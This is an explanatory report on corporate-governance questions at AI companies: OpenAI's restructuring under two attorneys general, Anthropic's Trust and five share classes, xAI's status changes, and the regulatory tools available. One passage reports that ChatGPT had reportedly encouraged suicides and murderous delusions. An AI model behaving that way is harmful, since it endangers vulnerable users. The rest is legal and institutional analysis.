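# Should regulators constrain or only monitor changes in AI companies' corporate structure?

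## What is corporate form, and what would monitoring or constraining it mean?

A company's corporate form is its legal type together with the rules in its charter, the founding document, on who controls it and for what purpose. The form determines who appoints the company's leaders and whose interests they must serve. Companies can change their form, as when a nonprofit turns its business into a for-profit company, a founder issues shares with extra votes, or a board asks shareholders to drop a commitment to the public good. American states have long supervised such changes at charities, but have mostly left other companies' changes to their directors and shareholders.

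The question of whether regulators should be able to block or set conditions on such changes at AI companies, or only monitor them, became pressing between October 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it changed the legal form of its for-profit arm and gave it ordinary shares. This followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general (chief law officers) of California and Delaware, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the same on 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI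 has filed preliminary papers for its own public share sale, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car maker. OpenAI's case appears to be the only one in which officials bargained over who would control the company.

### Charter, board, votes and duties

A charter sets a company's purpose, creates its classes of shares and gives each class its votes. Shareholders use those votes to elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Amending the charter usually requires a proposal from the board and then a shareholder vote. Someone with most of the votes can therefore choose the directors and, through them, change the charter, unless it protects another class of shares.

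Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the body they serve. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who breach it. A charity has no shareholders, so it is mainly the state's attorney general who enforces the duty.

A company's corporate form is governed by the law of the state where it incorporates, which need not be the state where it operates. Delaware is the usual choice, and 68.2% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, while SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

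### The forms that matter here

A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to owners, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. It must also use its assets for its stated purpose, and this second rule made OpenAI's plans contentious. In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed that the nonprofit give up absolute control of the business in return for shares. Professor Dorff of UCLA cited this rule in objecting to the proposal in an interview with Engadget. Control of a leading AI developer was one of the nonprofit's most important assets. The restructuring that OpenAI completed ten months later left the nonprofit in control.

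An ordinary corporation may pay its profits to shareholders, and its directors serve the shareholders' financial interests. This duty constrains directors most in a takeover. A 1986 Delaware ruling on the cosmetics company Revlon requires the board of a listed company to sell to the highest bidder in certain conditions.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns, a public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people the company affects. Maryland passed the first PBC statute in 2010, and Delaware followed. The "B Corp" label is a separate, private certificate without legal force. Professor Dammann of the University of Texas told Engadget that he was fairly confident the Revlon rule does not apply to PBCs, so a board could turn away a rich buyer it distrusted, though no court has decided the point. It is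 also doubtful how far the balancing duty binds directors in everyday business. The board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The PBC form thus gives directors legal cover to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives much less help to outsiders who want to make them do so.

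Any for-profit company can also divide its shares into classes with different voting rights, known as dual-class stock. Usually, insiders get ten votes a share and the public gets one. If a founder holds only ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder can outvote the rest with just over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%. Among US companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

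Meta's public shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholder activists, quotes Meta's warning to investors that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes. He holds more than 61%, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Alphabet, Google's parent, also has one-vote and ten-vote shares, plus a third class with no vote. Its Class B shares carry about 58.8% of the voting power, according to a 2026 prospectus supplement on the site of the broker Stifel.

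SpaceX went further. Besides creating ten-vote shares, its charter lets Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to both provisions in a letter to the company (CII, 2026).

The last arrangement takes the choice of directors away from investors and gives it to a body with a mission. The OpenAI Foundation, the PBC's nonprofit parent, appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, even though it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one share that elects a majority of the board. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and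 must work through the directors they elect.

The table below shows how five American developers combined these forms in late November 2026. For Google and xAI, which are units of larger companies, it shows control of the parent. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) confirms that Alphabet owns all of Google, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) sets out Musk's voting power.

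| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent; not listed | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | PBC; listed | The Trust elects a majority; the seven founders' joint share has 50.1% of the votes for the others | Lichtenberg |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation; listed | Elon Musk, with about 83.6% of the votes expected after the listing | SpaceX |
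| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation; listed | Shareholders, with about 58.8% of the votes in Class B | Stifel |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation; listed | Shareholders, with more than 61% of the votes under Mark Zuckerberg's control | PRI |

### From disclosure to a required form

Officials can oversee a company's form with tools of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

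1. Public disclosure: the company must publish its form and any change to it. Anthropic described its five share classes in the registration statement for its listing.
2. Private reporting: the company gives information to an official who keeps it confidential. Anthropic (2026) sent a draft of that statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 1 June, almost five months before the public filing.
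3. Advance notice: the company must tell an official about a planned change and wait for a set period. The official can ask questions but cannot stop the change.
4. Notice plus a right to sue: the official can also ask a court to block the change. US merger review works this way for large deals.
5. Negotiated conditions: the company accepts commitments, and the official in return does not object. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), which preserves the Foundation's power over the PBC's board, is the main example.
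6. Prior approval: the change may not take effect until a regulator consents.
7. Required form: a rule prescribes the structure itself. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, although a company with one controlling shareholder can claim an exemption. SpaceX has that "controlled company" status, as investingLive (2026) reported.

Monitoring covers disclosure, private reporting and advance notice, which leave the final decision to the company. Negotiated conditions, prior approval and a required corporate form are constraints because they allow an official or a rule to override what the company wants.

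Notice plus a right to sue lies between monitoring and constraining because only a judge can block a change. The official must persuade a court that the change breaks existing law, not merely that another structure would be safer. A company that needs prior approval must wait for the regulator's decision, whereas a company facing a lawsuit can often go ahead unless the judge orders a halt. Still, a credible threat to sue can lead a company to negotiate, and the official may then win commitments that no statute allows the official to impose.

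Early notice of a change matters because a right to sue can expire. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to undo its conversion, and a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. His was a private suit decided on its own facts, but an official who learns of a change late could face a similar problem.

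The name of a procedure is a poor guide to how much it constrains a company. BaFin, the German financial regulator, "approved" SpaceX's prospectus on 5 June 2026, but only as complete, comprehensible and consistent. The prospectus carries a warning that this approval is not an endorsement of the company. BaFin was checking disclosure and did not decide whether one man should hold more than four-fifths of the votes.

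Monitoring can still have effects, since investors, journalists and legislators can act on what they learn. In SpaceX's case the effect on the structure was small. Pension fund officials complained in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that the share design violated the principle of "one share, one vote", and the Council of Institutional Investors also objected in June. SpaceX went public days later, and Parekh still put Musk's portion of the votes at 84% in November. Disclosure rules aim to ensure that buyers know what they are getting, and SpaceX's buyers did. But people who use Grok or are affected by it had no vote and were not being offered shares they could turn down.

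Meta's shareholders have asked for both monitoring and constraint, though as investors rather than regulators. The proposal that ICCR supports would have Meta report vote counts separately for each share class, which would show outsiders how far ordinary shareholders disagree with Zuckerberg. Its backers stress that it would leave the capital structure alone. The proposal that PRI lists would have the board phase out the extra votes that one class carries, within seven years or another period it could justify. Ordinary shareholders could then outvote Zuckerberg.

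### Rules on form and rules on conduct

All of these tools could also apply to a company's conduct. Rules on form determine who makes decisions, while rules on conduct limit what anyone in charge may do, for instance by requiring tests before a model's release or banning a use. Either kind of rule can be strong or weak. SpaceX faces a strong rule on conduct because it must get launch and reentry licences from the Federal Aviation Administration in advance, and it warns investors that delays in getting them would disrupt its business. The securities rules on its form were weaker, calling for disclosure of Musk's power to choose the board.

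To write a rule on conduct, a regulator must know in advance which acts are dangerous, and in AI that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A rule on form needs less foresight because it leaves the decision to people who can judge each case as it comes, but it doesn't guarantee what they will decide. Anthropic's trustees could elect directors who approve a reckless release, while a founder with absolute control could refuse one. Fiduciary duty falls between the two kinds of rule, because it is part of a company's form but also specifies whose interests directors must weigh when they act.

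Officials can negotiate commitments about a company's corporate form and about other matters in the same agreement. OpenAI's California memorandum protects the Foundation's control of the board, which is a matter of form. It also commits OpenAI to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in California, which is unrelated to who makes decisions.

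## What can an AI company change without a regulator's consent?

The directors and shareholders of most American companies can change almost any rule about who controls the company, and the state only records the change. OpenAI was an exception because a charity controlled it, and attorneys general supervise charities. No charity controlled Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose most of its board and later gave its founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. xAI gave up its public benefit status and then went through two mergers. Neither company appears to have needed an official's approval of who would control it.

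### Amending a Delaware charter

Section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets out the usual procedure for amending a corporate charter. The board first adopts a resolution that contains the amendment and declares it advisable. With narrow exceptions, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then vote for it, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The company then files a certificate of amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State, who checks the paperwork and collects a fee but cannot reject an amendment because the new structure seems unwise.

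The law gives minority shareholders some protection. If an amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it in a separate vote. If a charter requires a larger vote for a decision, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement. Founders can therefore make a structure quite hard to change, but on terms that they and their investors choose.

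Stockholders can approve a charter amendment by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. In a private company where a few people hold most of the votes, the board can propose a change, the holders can approve it and the company can file it on the same day. Outsiders may find out only if somebody looks up the filing.

A merger can achieve the same result, since the merger agreement can replace the surviving company's charter. A merger also needs a board resolution and, usually, a majority of the outstanding votes. The separate class vote does not automatically apply to mergers, so a class that wants protection in a merger has to negotiate for it.

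### What public benefit status adds

Delaware's PBC provisions add to these rules. Section 365 imposes the balancing duty and protects directors who carry it out. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, so a user harmed by a chatbot cannot sue them for striking the wrong balance, though the user may have other legal claims.

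Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company met its objectives. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

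Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Listing therefore made Anthropic's directors easier to sue. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so a 2% stake would be worth roughly $28 billion at the offer price of $83. A $2 million stake is about 24,000 shares, which a small fund could buy. An attorney general cannot bring such a suit, because only stockholders can.

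Dropping PBC status has become easier. When Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, an ordinary corporation needed the votes of 90% of its outstanding stock to become one, and a PBC needed two-thirds to give up the status. The legislature cut the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 it removed the special votes in both directions, so the ordinary majority in Section 242 can now end a company's commitment as a PBC unless its charter sets a higher bar. The 2020 change also made PBC status more attractive to established companies such as Veeva Systems, a listed software developer that became a PBC in 2021.

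### How Anthropic built its Trust

Anthropic decided that PBC status was not enough. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company reasoned that AI could do very serious harm to people who never deal with its developers and so cannot bargain over that harm. Corporate law gives only stockholders the power to elect, remove and sue directors, and PBC status does not change that. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with no financial interest in the company.

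In 2021, the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust. At the close of a later funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust could hold. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised more money.

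Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no beneficiaries. Anthropic can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but the public cannot. The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to keep customers' information confidential. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

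By default, Delaware law would let the Trust's class of stock veto any amendment that damaged its rights. Because the arrangement was new, the lawyers wrote an exception into Anthropic's charter and the trust agreement that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so no outsider could tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because a safeguard against investors is worth little if a modest group of them can remove it, and the size of the required supermajority was not public.

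The Trust's power over Anthropic's board grew on schedule. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, Trust-appointed directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was appointed. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure is a better model than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could still terminate the Trust.

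### Five classes of shares

The November 2026 listing changed this arrangement considerably. According to Financer, Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares for about $81.3 billion. The company also adopted a charter with five classes of common stock. The table summarises these classes, based on Lichtenberg and on *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times).

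| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
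| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders far more power than their stock would. Based on holdings listed in Financial Express, they own about a tenth of Anthropic between them. Each has promised to give away 80% of that stock, but neither the gifts nor any new shares that Anthropic issues will reduce their votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share and a majority decides, so four people can direct 50.1% of the general vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the public shareholders decide.

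Large investors received much less influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and suppliers have contractual rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner sees no sign that a supplier has used these rights to press the company. Still, a rule that dealt only with votes would not cover these rights.

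### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the founders can choose those directors alone. The Trust elects three more directly. It nominally holds the seventh seat too, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

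The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but it has less power in a dispute than this suggests. Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a model's release and the founders wanted to go ahead. The trustees could replace three directors with people who shared their view, but they would need a fourth vote to instruct management or dismiss the chief executive. That vote would have to come from a director they could not replace without the founders' committee. The founders would also have three safe votes and need a fourth, so the seventh director would decide.

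Under Delaware's default rules, four directors could also propose dropping Anthropic's public benefit status, and the founders could then approve the change with their 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic's charter may well be stricter. According to The Standard, Anthropic told investors that directors would have to follow its public benefit provisions even if Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the mission. The duty would remain, but the board would still decide how to weigh the competing interests.

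Anthropic's trustees have changed almost completely since 2023, and no regulator had a say in the appointments. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Of those five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The membership supports that reading, although a trustee without a technical background can still hire advisers or ask hard questions.

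### Dissolving the Trust, and outliving the founders

Dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Compared with the earlier supermajority requirement, this protects the Trust much better against outside investors, since a single founder can block them, but less well against the founders themselves.

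Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over whether a model was safe to release, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. thezvi reads the filing the same way. Employees who aren't founders hold Class E shares, which thezvi says carry votes in near proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. Both assume that the founders need the employees' support, so the founders' 50.1% probably isn't enough to decide this vote. Needing that support is a real obstacle for the founders, but employees are an unreliable check because delaying a major release could lower the value of their combined equity, which NPR puts at about $232 billion.

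Dissolving the Trust would also be slow and easy to notice, and one dissenting founder could stop it. The more ordinary risk is that the founders can win the seventh director's vote and so never need to dissolve the Trust.

The founders' share can expire. If the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The redemption therefore happens at least 540 days after the departure that triggers the rule. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers slower. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would gain power in the long run. However, three founders are enough to prevent that, and they could remain for decades.

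### How the company and its critics read the structure

Anthropic presents the founders' control as protection for its mission. In an early version of the prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company wrote that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from theirs. The structure could also discourage an unwanted merger, and the company said that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and would not bend to business or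 political pressure.

Anthropic's defence is strongest against takeovers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, that Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Public benefit status is meant to let a board refuse such an offer. Anthropic's board is also well protected from a buyer who appeals directly to shareholders, since no buyer can outvote the founders.

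Gadinis is less confident about disputes inside the company. He said the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and, if they disagree with management, "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors. He told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, for several months in 2026, but that the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. This is weak evidence of the Trust's own power, because the founders wanted the delay too. Only a disagreement between them could test that power, and none is publicly known.

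Gadinis also expects the listing to make Anthropic more open, because securities law requires disclosure and the company wants investors' trust. The Trust's history supports this. The conditions for overriding it were largely private for three years, and the public learned most of them when Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

### What the securities regulator reviewed

Anthropic did need one official decision before its listing, because a company cannot complete a public sale of shares until the SEC declares its registration statement effective. When Anthropic submitted its draft in June, it said it would have the option to go public after the SEC's review. The SEC declared the final version effective on 18 November.

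The SEC's staff check whether a registration statement gives investors the information the law requires and whether it is misleading. They can ask for changes, and the agency can stop a sale if the statement contains a material falsehood. The staff do not judge whether the investment is a good one. The SEC also cannot refuse a company's registration because seven people hold half the votes, or because the safeguards for a trust are too weak. US law makes it an offence to tell buyers that the SEC has approved an offering on its merits.

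The SEC's staff could therefore have asked Anthropic to explain more clearly how the seventh director is chosen, but could not have required that the Trust alone choose that director. Any requests they made are not yet public, because the SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company. Here, that means mid-December at the earliest.

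Many state regulators could once refuse a share offering they thought unfair to investors, and some objected to unequal voting rights. In 1996 Congress took away that power over shares listed on the national exchanges.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, exempts "controlled companies" from some of its governance rules. Like SpaceX, Anthropic has this status, in its case because the Trust can elect a majority of the board. It uses the exemption only for its nominating committee, which must consent to the seventh director. Nasdaq also forbids listed companies to reduce existing shareholders' votes disproportionately, for example by issuing new shares with extra votes. This rule will limit what Anthropic can do from now on, but it did not prevent the founders from taking 50.1% of the votes before the company went public.

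### xAI's three changes

xAI's history shows how little of this a private company needs to explain. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped the status, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk had by then sued OpenAI for straying from its founding purpose. Nevada leaves the decision to a company's own directors and stockholders, and its Secretary of State records the result. More than a year passed before the change became widely known.

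In March 2025 Elon Musk's xAI merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which he also controlled. The all-share deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. One xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had told investors about the merger but had not asked for their approval. The deal put a chatbot and a platform where millions read the news in the same company, and as far as is publicly known it required no consent from anyone outside Musk's companies.

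The third change was SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026. Federal law generally requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of a large merger, but it exempts some deals in which the same person holds at least half the votes in both companies. If Musk's holdings met that test, the companies did not even have to give notice. No official appears to have attached conditions to any of the three changes.

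Keeping its benefit status probably would not have made much difference to xAI. The law that created the status gave outsiders no power over the company's directors, and after the purchase SpaceX was the only shareholder who could complain. Disclosing the change might have mattered more, because customers and employees who believed the company was bound to a public purpose would at least have known when it no longer was.

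### Moving to Nevada or Texas

A company can also change the law that governs it by reincorporating, or moving its legal home to another state. Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every stockholder to convert directly into a company of another state, though it could avoid this requirement by merging into a new company there. Delaware then reduced the requirement to a board resolution and approval from a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The company files papers in both states, but officials in neither state decide whether the move is good for the people it affects.

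Elon Musk's companies made the practice of reincorporating in another state famous. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Within weeks SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move that June. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the pay ruling in December 2025.

Reincorporating in Nevada or Texas appeals to directors and controlling shareholders mostly because it lowers their risk of lawsuits. In Nevada, directors are generally liable for damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would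 be worth more than $50 billion.

Shareholders who object to a company's move to another state have little recourse. When the travel company TripAdvisor planned to move from Delaware to Nevada, minority shareholders sued, arguing that the move would protect its controlling shareholder at their expense. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in February 2025 that judges should defer to the board, because the possibility of fewer future lawsuits was not a special benefit to the people in control. The following month, Delaware's legislature responded to companies leaving the state by making suits against controlling shareholders harder to win.

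AI companies could avoid constraints in a state's corporate law by reincorporating elsewhere. If Delaware restored the two-thirds vote for dropping public benefit corporation (PBC) status, or required a regulator's consent, a company that disliked the rule could leave by a majority stockholder vote, unless the rule also covered departures. At Anthropic, the founders could probably carry that vote, but four of the seven directors would have to propose the move first.

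## How did two attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring?

Charity law gave officials power over OpenAI that they did not have over Anthropic or xAI. When OpenAI's board proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to stop it. OpenAI negotiated with them instead, and in October 2025 it accepted about 20 commitments in return for the attorneys general's promise not to object.

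### The duty behind the power

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) created a Delaware non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Since an amendment in 2020, the corporation's stated purpose has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

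Delaware's attorney general enforces a charity's duties on behalf of its beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On that reading, Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who is elected only by Delaware's voters, was acting for everyone OpenAI's technology might help or harm.

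California relied on a different law, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. It also covers nonprofits from other states, such as OpenAI, that do business or hold assets in California.

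Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign that wrote to both attorneys general in April 2025, made the fullest public argument for using these powers. The letter's signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, several corporate law professors and three Nobel laureates. They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An act that clearly threatens the purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest approved it. The signatories added that California courts do not let a charity divert its assets to a different cause merely because the new one is also worthy.

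They therefore argued that no price would be adequate, because a nonprofit whose purpose is the safe development of AGI could not buy comparable influence with the proceeds of selling a leading AI developer. They cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court thought that even a price above the shares' market value would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind judges in California or Delaware, and no court decided whether OpenAI's plan broke the law. But the argument was plausible enough to make a lawsuit a serious risk.

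The risk mattered because delay could cost OpenAI funding. According to a company court filing quoted in the April letter, recent investors had insisted on terms that let them withhold money, or take it back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. An attorney general could therefore put pressure on OpenAI without suing.

### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

OpenAI raised about $130.5 million in donations, but by 2019 it had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it needed. So it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit ran the subsidiary through a wholly owned management company. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting this.

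OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago professor who signed the April letter, put the cap at 100 times the money invested. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

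The December 2024 plan would have removed most of this. OpenAI (2024) said it aimed to choose the structure best for the mission's long-term success, make the nonprofit sustainable, and equip each arm to do its part. A new PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff to work on health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" and asked how the company would distribute voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

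### From petitions to the reversal of May 2025

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of a possible conversion. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), so it would have started in the spring of 2024.

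On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 17 April, Not For Private Gain's letter asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. Jennings's office likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to give this account, since Altman needed the officials' goodwill and they wanted credit. But no one has offered a better explanation for why the board argued in December for giving up control and then chose in May to keep it.

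SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that control was the one key change to the plan, as the for-profit arm would still become a PBC and the caps on investors' returns would still be removed. OpenAI also kept disputing its critics' account of the law. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the petition of 9 April rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

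### Why control alone was not enough

In a follow-up letter of 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why the word "control" left much unresolved. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the subsidiary. A controlling shareholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes, but it cannot run the company.

The directors' duties would also change, because a PBC's balancing duty would bind them no matter who appointed them. If they released a risky model because they judged that the balance favoured it, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The campaign added that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

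This weakness would also limit the attorneys general, who supervise charities but not public benefit corporations. They could no longer oversee any decision that the nonprofit lost the power to make.

The letter proposed that OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's charter and give the nonprofit contractual powers to enforce that duty, including the power to dismiss directors and executives. The final agreements adopted narrower versions of both proposals.

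Safety became a larger part of the negotiation in September 2025, when the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, as quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Because safe AI was part of the charity's purpose, the officials could treat a chatbot's effect on its users as a question of charitable duty, an argument they could not have made to a company with an ordinary commercial purpose.

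### The deal of October 2025

OpenAI gave notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its memorandum on 27 October, Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth about $135 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of the equity was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held about 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which OpenAI says entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The company has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

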